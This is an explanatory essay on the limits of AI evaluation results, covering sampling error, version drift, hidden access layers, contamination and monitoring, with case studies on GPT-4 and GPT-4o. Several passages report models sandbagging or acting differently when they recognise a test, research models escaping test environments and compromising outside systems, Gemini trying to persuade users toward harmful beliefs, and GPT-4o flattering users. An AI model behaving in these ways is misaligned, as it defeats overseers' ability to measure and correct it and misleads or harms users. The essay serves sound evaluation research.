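# Why AI Assessment Results Fail to Generalise, and How to State Their Limits

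## What an AI assessment measures and how its result can fail to carry over

An AI assessment is one or more tests of an AI system, together with the conclusions people draw from them. Developers assess models before releasing them, government institutes look for dangerous abilities, and companies and public bodies check whether a product is good enough to use. In each case the tester examines one version of a system, accessed in one way, with a limited set of questions. The people who use the result usually want to know how the same product will behave under other conditions, such as six months later or in another language, but the score doesn't show whether the result still holds in those conditions.

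### How a test of a language model works

Most assessments today concern language models, programs that take in text and produce text in reply. The simplest tests run automatically. Testers assemble a set of questions, software sends each one to the model and stores the reply, and a scoring procedure marks it. The result is an average, such as 88% correct, or a count of failures, such as two dangerous replies out of 300. A benchmark is a ready-made set of questions with a fixed scoring method, which many testers share so that they can compare models. Automated benchmark tests can't serve every purpose, but they suit organisations short of time, expertise or money, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

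Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but longer replies need a judge, which may be a person but is often a second language model working from a written marking guide. Testers should check a model used this way against human judgements on a representative sample, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

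Models often give different replies to the same question, so testers may ask it several times, and the way they combine the attempts strongly affects the score. If a model gets a question right half the time, its average on that question is 50%, but it will pass about 97% of the time under a rule that counts one success in five attempts as a pass. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) warns more generally against confusing the quality a tester cares about with the formula that stands in for it. For example, benefits advice can match the reference answer and still confuse the person who asked.

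### The model and the configuration

The model is only part of what produces a score, even when people say that "the model" scored 88%. Strictly, a model is a set of weights, the numbers fixed by training. The configuration is everything that produced the result: the model version, access route, instructions, settings, tools, filters, test questions and scoring.

Most testers never have access to a model's weights. They use an API (application programming interface), which lets software send requests to the model. Each request goes to an endpoint, an address where one provider serves one model. A request often includes more than the question. It may start with a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's message and is often invisible to the user. The model may also run inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps, so that it can search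 a database, read the results and search again.

Carro and colleagues therefore distinguish a system's identity (its name, version and, where known, architecture) from its operational context, which includes the access route, settings, tools and computing budget. Two testers can name the same version and still have tested different things. For example, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra accepts requests through two interfaces but can call tools through only one, so a tester who uses the other measures the model without tools. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that different providers may also serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one limits how much text the model can take in or stores the weights at lower precision.

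A model's name may not identify a single version. Some names refer to snapshots, which are model versions with a fixed, usually dated, identifier. Others are aliases, which the provider can point at a new version without changing the name. Google swaps the model behind its alias gemini-flash-latest with every new release, after two weeks' notice by email. OpenAI changed the model behind chat-latest four times between June and November 2026, although it calls chat-latest a snapshot. Aliases and snapshots can also look alike. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot.

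Even a snapshot doesn't fix every part of the system. Anthropic keeps the weights fixed for a given identifier but can change the software around them, including the request router, the classifiers that screen for unsafe content, and the logic that picks each next piece of text. It says these updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. Differences at other providers can be larger. In September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded how both models read images, and recommended that customers who use images rerun their evaluations.

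### An invented example, and the interval around its score

The following case is invented. In March 2026 a public agency tests a chatbot that gives advice on welfare benefits, using an alias and connecting through an API. The agency has 50 base questions in English, 20 of them from a public benchmark, and puts each in six wordings, which makes 300 questions. The chatbot answers 264 of them correctly, or 88%. It gives no dangerous answers, which the agency defines as those that could make someone lose money they are entitled to. In September the agency wants to rely on this result for a public website with a million conversations a month, in English and Spanish.

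The precision of the 88% depends on what it is supposed to estimate. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on exactly the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, or performance across the broader universe of similar questions. The agency wants to estimate generalized accuracy, because it has no interest in its 300 questions for their own sake.

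Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, supplies the standard way to think about this. Suppose that the questions are a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. Another draw would have produced a somewhat different score. Sampling error is the gap between the score on the questions drawn and the average over the whole population, in so far as the gap comes from the luck of the draw. When each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error, which expresses the typical size of that gap, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For the agency:

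- standard error = √(0.88 × 0.12 / 300) ≈ 0.0188, or about 1.9 percentage points
- 95% confidence interval = 88% ± 1.96 × 1.88 points ≈ 88% ± 3.7 points, or roughly 84.3% to 91.7%

The 95% means that if the agency repeated the exercise many times, with 300 new questions each time, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true average.

This calculation assumes 300 independent answers, but the six wordings of a question will tend to succeed or fail together, so the real interval is probably wider. The formula is also useless for the dangerous answers, since zero failures out of 300 would give an interval of zero width.

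A more basic limit is that the interval accounts only for chance in which questions were drawn. With 1,200 independent questions, the agency could halve the interval to about ±1.8 points, but asking the chatbot more English questions in March would not reduce the uncertainty about how it performs in Spanish or in September.

### Three steps from the test to the website

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, proposes describing the source and target of any such inference in five fields and comparing them field by field. In the agency's case, the source and target differ in all five fields.

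| Field | The test | The intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The chatbot behind the alias in March | The website, with whatever the alias points to by then |
| Population | 300 English questions built from 50 | A million conversations a month, in English and Spanish |
| Conditions | Separate questions, sent by software through the API | Members of the public typing into a website |
| Outcome | Share of correct answers; count of dangerous ones | Whether people get sound advice, and whether any lose money |
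| Period | March 2026 | September 2026 onwards |

To get from one column to the other, the agency has to make three inferences, and each needs its own evidence.

One inference runs from the questions tested to other English questions of the same kind, put to the same chatbot in the same month. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that together justify it. The test data must be independent of the model, they must be independent samples from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. Contamination, the exposure of a model to test questions or answers, breaks the first condition. The 20 public benchmark questions, which account for 120 of the 300 answers, may have been in the chatbot's training data. The sample may also be too small to reveal rare failures. If one conversation in 10,000 goes dangerously wrong, a test of 300 questions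 will very probably miss the problem, but the website would produce about a hundred such conversations a month.

Even this inference, the most modest of the three, can fail. Researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, by following the original procedure for collecting pictures. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that well-known models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, which the researchers attributed to subtle differences in how they had gathered the data. The ranking of the models stayed the same, so the original scores still showed which model was better, but they overstated how often the models would be right on the new pictures.

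The agency must also justify applying results from the configuration it tested to the configuration in use. Version drift is a change in the tested system after the assessment that makes the result out of date. By September, for example, the alias may point to a different model. A hidden access layer is anything between the tester and the model that affects answers and that the tester cannot observe. The provider might, for example, send the website's traffic to a cheaper model at busy times, or run it through a filter that was not applied to the March requests. Reynolds points out that a shared product name is no evidence that the system has stayed the same. Reynolds also describes how vendors of legal-research tools reasoned from a part to the whole. They advertised their products as free of hallucinations (invented facts or citations) because the products drew on trusted legal databases.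 A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries for two of the main vendors' tools.

The remaining inference, from test conditions to real use, depends on external validity, the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions in which it was obtained. Context transfer fails when a result doesn't hold for tasks, users, languages or settings other than those tested. The agency tested no Spanish, and its tidy, separate questions may also bear little resemblance to a long exchange with a worried claimant who leaves out many of the facts. A language model's behaviour may also shift when cues in the input suggest a test, and real users are unlikely to supply those cues. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists this shift among the common problems.

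These failures can combine, and good evidence for each inference separately isn't always enough. Reynolds shows why with a hypothetical law firm. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from a product that finds its own sources. Both figures can be accurate while a fifth of the finished memos omit a case that controls the outcome, because neither study measured omissions, and multiplying the two percentages would hide that gap.

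The agency could have a similar problem if it tried to deal with version drift by putting the same 300 questions to the chatbot again in September. A newer model may have trained on public benchmark questions that the March model had not. If the score rose from 88% to 92%, the agency couldn't tell from the total whether the chatbot had become better at benefits advice or had only trained on more of the test questions, and it would still have no result for Spanish.

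## Four views of what a test result supports

People who study AI assessment would give the welfare agency different advice about its 88%. Some would tell it to claim nothing about Spanish or about September until it could defend each step in writing. Others would set the 88% aside and ask only whether this chatbot had beaten its rivals on the same questions. Many outside testers would say the problem is the API, which hides most of what they need to see. And some researchers and officials would put more of the effort into monitoring the website once it is live. These views overlap, and a person can hold more than one, but they rest on different premises.

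### A result covers only the conditions of the test

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out the strictest version. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and their concern is tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking or designing biological weapons. Developers usually list the ways a system could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do them. If the model can't, they infer that it is probably safe to release. That inference needs three assumptions:

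- The evaluators have thought of every relevant route to harm, including routes that only the AI system might find.
- No system that fails the proxy task could succeed at the real one. If there is an unexpected way to do the harmful task, failing the proxy shows very little.
- The evaluators got the best performance out of the model that it can give.

Predictions about future models need seven more assumptions. One is that warning signs will appear long enough before the dangerous ability for someone to notice them.

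Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify the three assumptions when the danger is a person misusing the model, but they see no clear way to do so when the danger is a system acting on its own. They want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions and defend them to outside experts. If the defence fails, they say, nobody should draw conclusions "beyond the specific tests", and in high-risk cases development should stop. They would still run the tests, because a test can reveal a danger even when it can't establish safety.

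Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, reach a milder version of this position through psychometrics, the study of educational and psychological tests. They adopt the view that validity depends on the claim drawn from a test, so the same score can support one claim well and another badly. Suppose a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It is reasonable to claim that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, since the two kinds of problem use overlapping techniques. The claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert is much harder to justify. The paper calls textbook accuracy a criterion, which a tester can measure directly, and mathematical reasoning a construct, an abstract quality that testers can measure only through indicators.

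They ask for more evidence as the gap between the measurement and the claim widens. They group that evidence under five questions: whether the test covers the relevant cases, whether it agrees with an accepted standard or predicts later outcomes, whether it captures the construct and nothing else, whether the result holds in other settings, and what happens when people act on the score. But they also object to rejecting a result because it can't support the broadest claim. The agency's 88% is weak evidence that the chatbot "gives sound benefits advice", but decent evidence that in March it answered most English questions of this type correctly, which may be enough for some decisions.

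Batalis (2026), a biochemist who now writes on AI, makes the same point in *What Did We Actually Measure?*. Few people can name the capital of Laos from memory, but many could pick Vientiane out of a list that also had London, Paris and Rome. A multiple-choice benchmark measures the ability to recognise an answer, but readers tend to credit the model with the ability to recall it. Similarly, spotting errors planted in published laboratory protocols doesn't show that a model can help someone rescue a failed experiment. Batalis thinks one experiment rarely answers the whole question, but doesn't think this makes the tests bad.

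One way to find the missing step is to write the claim in a fixed form. *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* uses the template "an amount of a concept in a population of instances". For the agency, that might be the share (amount) of dangerous answers (concept) in a month of website conversations in English and Spanish (population of instances). Its March test took no samples from that population. NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, similarly calls for qualified claims. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which reviews recommendations from 52 studies, cites a reminder from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, that assessors should acknowledge the basic limits of measurement.

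This view is better at ruling out claims than at helping people make decisions. Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that developers can't currently justify many of the assumptions on their list. If their rule were applied strictly, most safety assessments couldn't support the decisions that prompted them. Declaring an assumption also doesn't make it safer. The agency could publish the sentence "we assume that Spanish answers are as good as English ones" and still give bad advice in Spanish.

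### Scores are unreliable, but rankings hold

This view rests on the rebuilt ImageNet test, in which scores fell but the ranking of models held. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) reported that experiment in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* and also rebuilt a smaller benchmark, CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 pictures from the same photo-sharing site as the original, uploaded in a similar period, and hired online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. Accuracy fell on ImageNet by the equivalent of roughly five years of progress, and on CIFAR-10 by between 3 and 15 percentage points.

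To find the cause, they split the change in a model's error rate into three parts. Let S be the old test set and S′ the new one, let D and D′ be the wider populations of pictures behind them, and let L be the share of pictures a model gets wrong. Then:

L(S) − L(S′) = (L(S) − L(D)) + (L(D) − L(D′)) + (L(D′) − L(S′))

The last bracket is chance variation in which new pictures the researchers drew. With 10,000 pictures it should stay within about one point, so it can't explain a drop of 11 points or more. The first bracket, the adaptivity gap, is the advantage models gain when researchers spend years tuning them against one test set. If this were the main cause, the newer models should have fallen furthest because they had been tuned the most, but the models with the highest original scores, which were mostly newer, fell slightly less. That leaves the middle bracket, the distribution gap, meaning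 the new pictures were a little harder. As a check, the researchers kept only the easiest candidate pictures, and the models' accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels.

The drop was also regular. On ImageNet a straight line fits the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A model with 80% on the old pictures would therefore get about 68.6% on the new ones, and a model with 70% would get about 57.5%. Both scores fall by more than 11 points, but the gap between the models widens slightly. Some models with close scores changed places. The first-placed model went from 82.9% to 72.2% and dropped to third, while the fourth-placed model moved up to first, also with 72.2%. AlexNet, a much older model, was 64th on both lists.

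Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, generalises this pattern into an account of what benchmarks are good for. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that absolute scores don't carry over even between similar datasets, but rankings do to a surprising degree. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web pictures, making it as unlike ImageNet as they could except in size. When they retrained the main models of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main thing science gets out of benchmarks.

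The argument holds only if new conditions make the questions harder or easier for all the models in roughly the same way, and the models are equally prepared. The ImageNet models were equally prepared because they all trained on the same pictures. Each language model developer uses its own, often secret, collection of text, so one model may have trained heavily on a task that hardly appears in another's training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) found that this distorts comparisons between models as well as their scores, and that it may explain why one model family appears better than another.

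One remedy is to give every model the same practice before the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried this with 61 models on 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With the models as released, the average τ between benchmarks was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs on average, ignoring ties. After every model had trained briefly on practice material for each benchmark, the average τ rose to 0.76, or agreement on about 88% of model pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

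This improves agreement between rankings, but the 61 models were small, with at most 14 billion weights, and the tester must be able to retrain each model. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) removes the need for practice material, though the tester must still adjust the model. More importantly, the harmonised ranking shows which model would be best after further training, whereas the agency is buying a finished chatbot. The ordinary test produces the rankings that agree least, but Zhang and colleagues accept that it is still the useful one for deployment-ready performance.

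Other evidence suggests that rankings hold up less well for language systems than they did for image systems. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) covers models that turn text into lists of numbers, for example so that software can search it. When the researchers reworded, translated, lengthened or shortened the test texts, the new rankings agreed with the old ones at an average τ of only 0.555 in English. They found that random variation in the rewriting was mostly not the cause. Liao, Taori and Schmidt (2022), in *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation*, note that new methods often disappoint on datasets similar to those in their own papers. Ludwig Schmidt also helped rebuild ImageNet.

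*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that comparisons must also meet the usual requirements for measurement. It examines the rate at which deliberate attacks make a model misbehave, and argues that using the same procedure on two models is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. Suppose one provider has trained its filter on a published list of attacks and another hasn't. Testing both products with that list measures familiarity with the list in the first and general resistance in the second.

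Manheim accepts in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that comparing models gives a noisy indication of relative ability, but says it reveals little in absolute terms. A ranking may be all the agency needs to choose between two chatbots, but even a perfectly stable ranking won't establish whether either is safe enough for people who depend on benefits.

### Testers see too little

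On this view, much of the uncertainty around a test result concerns facts that the developer knows or could find out. An outside tester has to guess which filters ran during the test and what was in the training data.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give the fullest argument. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the tester can also inspect the system's internals, including its weights and activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), and retrain it. The paper introduces a further category, outside-the-box access, which covers documentation, training data, deployment details and the developer's internal test results.

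They trace several limits on test results to black-box access. A tester who sees only the final answer can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. Contamination is harder to avoid without information about the training data. The results also depend heavily on which inputs the tester thought of, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the answers to those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. No finite number of questions can rule out a failure without further assumptions.

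Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can tell the model that the user is conservative or liberal and compare the replies, but finding no difference supports a conclusion only about the sampled conversations. With white-box access, the auditor can check whether a classifier can predict the user's stated politics from the model's internal activations. If it can't, that is stronger evidence that the model won't pander in this way, including in untested conversations. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are still imperfect.

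They also answer the worry that giving auditors access would leak trade secrets. Developers could let auditors run analyses remotely without copying the weights, or host the auditors in secure rooms on site, as nuclear facilities do with international inspectors.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) says that outside evaluators also often get too little time and information, and that the European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has drawn up minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the conditions state that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, but SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology abilities,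 got four with OpenAI's Astra model. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the Forum, told NPR that transparency was "quite poor overall right now".

Models that can recognise a test make the problem worse, because they may behave well only when observed. The Future of Life Institute (2026) recounts a warning from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that its preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model was not robust to sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, and that it had limited information about the model. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that evaluators now need white-box access for this reason. Some findings also reach outsiders only if a laboratory chooses to publish them. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, gives the example of research models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Nobody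 outside the laboratories could have discovered or verified this independently.

In September 2026 executives of six large AI companies pledged to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the results of such access are useful. The title's claim seems right as far as it goes. Access is an opportunity to collect evidence, and a tester can waste it. If the agency had the chatbot's weights and all its documentation but asked no questions in Spanish, it would have no measurement of the Spanish service.

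Casper and colleagues call white-box and outside-the-box access necessary for rigour but not sufficient. Deeper access can also create a problem because evaluators have secrets too, especially test questions that no model has seen (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025, *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*). An evaluator who runs those questions on the developer's servers may reveal them.

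Some auditing researchers also see more value in plain black-box tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it produces concrete evidence about the specific system and shows how that system would behave in practice. This is an advantage over studying weights in isolation, but only if the tester queries the same configuration that users will get.

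### The weight should move to monitoring in use

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) take the last view. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, they conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a model can do but never upper bounds. A model that completes a task in a test has shown that it can do at least that much. When a model fails, it may lack the ability or the testers may have asked in the wrong way, and they have no principled method for telling which.

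Their best example comes from computer security. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. A later project, Naptime, put the same model, with unchanged weights, in a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. The original 5% was therefore not a ceiling on what the model could do.

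Barnett and Thiergart accept that testing before release could in principle guard against misuse, provided that evaluators are better than attackers at getting dangerous results out of the model. Evaluators might have that advantage if they can retrain the model and attackers can't, but they could lose it against a well-funded government or after a leak of the weights. Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic about predicting future models or judging a system that might act against its developers' wishes, since such a system could underperform on purpose. In their account, a test that finds a danger marks the latest point at which someone must act.

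Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) make the case for monitoring in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a CAISI report (NIST AI 800-4) that draws on 87 papers and three workshops with federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. They call testing before release valuable but limited, because it mostly happens in controlled settings and because the same input can produce different outputs. They say monitoring should check that the system works as expected in real conditions, catch unforeseen outputs and drift, and show what happens when people use the system in new ways. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue from US public law that ongoing evaluation should replace one-off technical tests, and that existing law already gives government the authority for it.

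However, Rao and colleagues report that best practices, tested methods and even common terms for monitoring are still at an early stage, and that people in the field struggle to detect drift, keep logs across scattered infrastructure and get information about incidents. Monitoring can also miss failures that occur. If one in 10,000 of the agency's conversations goes dangerously wrong, staff who read a random 1,000 of them have less than a 10% chance of seeing even one failure. Complaints might reveal some, but a claimant who loses money through bad advice may never learn that the advice was bad.

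Monitoring also finds harm only after it has begun. This may be tolerable for a benefits website, since an agency can correct an error and repay the claimant. But Barnett and Thiergart warn that a powerful model could do catastrophic damage during training or internal use, before there is any public deployment to monitor. Although they share this view's doubts about testing, they would rather stop development than rely on monitoring.

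### Where the views are compatible

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when each claim has a clear scope. "Model A will probably stay ahead of model B on similar questions" is a narrow claim whose assumption can be stated and tested, so someone who insists on explicit assumptions can accept it. Casper and colleagues' first conclusion, that readers can't interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had, is also a reason to qualify claims. Monitoring needs access too, because the agency can record what people type into its website and what comes back, but only the provider can see which model produced the answer.

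Barnett and Thiergart's most pessimistic conclusions apply to assessments that judge a system by its observed behaviour. Casper and colleagues want white-box access partly so that assessors can examine more than behaviour, so their arguments are closer than they look. They disagree about how much that access would help. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that retraining a model can expose abilities beyond those of any human, because nobody could supply the training examples.

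The disagreement that matters most in practice is over what to do when an important assumption cannot be well justified. Barnett and Thiergart would halt development in high-risk cases, while Rao and colleagues present monitoring as a way to support confident adoption. Neither position follows from the test result alone, and which is right probably depends on whether the harm can be undone.

### What each view leads one to expect

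The views also imply different things about the five kinds of failure.

| Kind of failure | If results cover only the test conditions | If rankings hold | If lack of access is the main limit | If monitoring must carry the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version drift | Any update may undo a result, by an amount nobody can assume | Scores move, but clear leads between models survive | Provider records would explain most changes | Live use reveals changes that an old test misses |
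| Hidden access layers | A result obtained through an API may not hold for the website | Layers move competing products' scores by similar amounts | Disclosure would remove most of the problem | Only measurements on the live product include every layer |
| Context transfer | Results in one language or task are a weak guide to the next | Scores fall in the new context, and the order stays much the same | Knowledge of the model's internals and training data helps to predict where it will fail | Important failures appear in uses that nobody thought to test |
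| Contamination | A score on public questions may say little about new ones | The order holds once all models have had equal practice | Training data would show which questions a model has seen | Fresh questions from real users give a truer picture |
| Rare failures | A count of zero supports only a limited claim about similar uses | Rankings help little, because two counts of zero are a tie | White-box methods find failures that ordinary questions miss | Some failures appear only at the scale of real use |

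The expectations about rankings are the easiest to check. If the model that leads in English also leads in Spanish, after an update, and through a different provider, buyers can choose by rank even if every score changes. Frequent reversals between models whose scores were far apart would be strong evidence against stable rankings. The useful cases for judging access are those in which people can use a developer's records to explain a failure that outsiders could only observe, or in which testers with full access still missed something that users later found. Monitoring has to be judged by whether the people watching a system notice a failure before it does much harm, and whether a cheap test before release would have caught it anyway.

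The view that every step needs separate evidence is harder to test, because it limits what people may conclude and makes few predictions. It would still look excessive if results regularly carried over to untested conditions, because the agency would then be paying for Spanish tests, repeat tests and tests of the live website that almost never changed its decision.

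## Changes to the model after the assessment

Suppose the welfare agency repeats its March test in September and the chatbot scores 84% where it had scored 88%. The drop may be chance. If it isn't, four different things could have changed:

- The provider may have changed the weights, by training the model further or by pointing the alias at a different model.
- Someone may have changed the settings or instructions, such as the system prompt or the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers.
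- The connected data or tools may have changed. If benefit rates rise in April and the chatbot's database includes them before the agency corrects its marking guide, right answers will count as wrong.
- The test itself may have changed. If a language model marks the answers and its provider has updated it, the marking in September may be stricter than it was in March.

All four can produce the same lower number. Most published measurements concern the weights.

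### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports the best-known measurements of such changes. It compares the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI offered both snapshots at the same time, so the study measured what customers would experience on moving from one version to the next, not the effect of a secret update. Customers eventually had to move because OpenAI kept each snapshot available for only a few months.

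In the first version of the study, the researchers asked each snapshot whether 500 numbers were prime and told it to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Many readers took the fall as evidence that GPT-4 had got worse.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called them prime, and the June version almost always called them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the default guess had changed and that none of the four snapshots could test whether a number was prime. In one reply, the March version listed the divisors it needed to try and then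 simply asserted that none of them divided the number.

Their wider point is that capability and behaviour differ. A model acquires its capabilities in a long and expensive first stage of training. Providers then regularly adjust its behaviour through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. A lower score on one prompt shows that the model's behaviour has changed, but a different prompt may still elicit the capability.

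Chen and colleagues revised the paper and added 500 composite numbers to the test. On the balanced set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1% in the June version, which called almost every number composite. Always answering "composite" would score 50%, so this confirms the objection for the June version.

That explanation fits the March version less well. If the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must also have recognised about 70% of the composites to score 84.0% overall. The choice of composites probably explains much of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30, so that shortcuts such as checking the last digit wouldn't work. But about 95% of the composites in their range, 1,000 to 20,000, have such a factor, and the revised paper included composites of every kind. The March version may therefore have been able to spot easy composites,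 an ability the June version didn't show on the same prompt. The June version also didn't follow the instruction to think step by step. In the first version of the study, its replies averaged about 4 characters, compared with 821 for the March version.

The distinction may not matter much to a customer, since Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behaviour can break a product as thoroughly as a loss of ability. In another of the tests by Chen and colleagues, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. Once the researchers removed the marks, the share that passed rose from 52% to 70%, so the update had improved the code but broken any product that ran it unedited. By contrast, the update helped a question-answering agent that searched Wikipedia. GPT-4's share of exact answers rose from 1.2%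 to 37.8%, at least partly because the agent's software needed replies in a fixed format that the March version had often failed to follow.

The study also found that a clear lead can reverse after an update. One task was to count the "happy" numbers in a range (a number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits ends at 1). With step-by-step instructions, GPT-4 scored 83.6% in March and GPT-3.5 scored 30.6%, but in June GPT-4 scored 35.2% and GPT-3.5 scored 48.2%. This may be another changed default, since the June version of GPT-4 mostly replied that there was exactly one happy number. Still, a buyer who had chosen GPT-4 for this task based on the March scores would have had the worse model by June.

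### Updates to models in use

In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would try to talk people into harmful beliefs. One model received a statement to argue for, another played the user, and a third judged whether each message was an attempt at persuasion. On the most clearly harmful topics, such as mass murder and human trafficking, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade the user about 30% of the time. The rates differed across three release dates of Gemini 2.5 Pro. After the researchers had shared an early version of the work with Google, the current release made far fewer attempts on those topics.

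The timing suggests that Google acted on the finding, though the study doesn't establish this. If developers fix the failures that testers report to them, published failures may go out of date faster than published passes.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. Willison (2025), a software developer commenting on OpenAI's account, notes that GPT-4o in ChatGPT had had five major updates since its launch.

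OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it and said, in a passage Willison quotes, that its offline evaluations, especially those of behaviour, "generally looked good". Willison's main criticism is that OpenAI let the results of automated evaluations and A/B tests (trials of two versions on real users) override the impressions of testers who had tried the model by hand. If none of the tests measure flattery, a model can become more flattering and still get good results.

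More access wouldn't have solved this problem, because OpenAI had complete access to its own model. OpenAI acted within three days of release, which is a point in favour of monitoring, but users can recognise flattery more easily than bad benefits advice. If testers had already sensed the problem, their judgement was a simple check that OpenAI had before release and gave too little weight.

A product can also get worse while the model's weights stay the same. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that this had happened to Claude Code, its coding agent, because of product changes. A tester who queried the model directly, rather than through Claude Code, might have seen no difference.

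### Did a pinned snapshot change in 2026?

Customers who want stability can pin their requests to a dated snapshot. Liu (2026) claims in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* that one such snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, changed without notice between May and June 2026. If so, pinning would be much less useful than it seems.

In Liu's study of models as judges, a program chose among 11 ways of instructing a model to answer. A judge model compared the answers in pairs, and the program then favoured the instructions that won. Liu measured how strongly practice on one type of task changed the program's preferences on another. On this measure, 0 means no carry-over and anything above 0.5 is strong. With the GPT-4o snapshot as judge, the average over eight runs in May was 1.176. In June, all eight runs gave exactly 0. Liu calls a silent update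 "the only plausible explanation".

There are other plausible explanations. Both batches went through api2d, a proxy service that relays customers' requests to OpenAI. The proxy could have served a different model in June, or its requests could have failed. The program also picks instructions partly at random, so runs should differ slightly even if the judge model had changed. Eight exact zeros look more like the result of a program that had stopped updating its preferences. Liu excluded another GPT-4o run, in which preference concentration and accuracy were both 0, as a "data artifact". Zeros also appeared in 83% of one batch of runs with a Qwen judge and 97% of runs with DeepSeek, which an OpenAI update can't explain.

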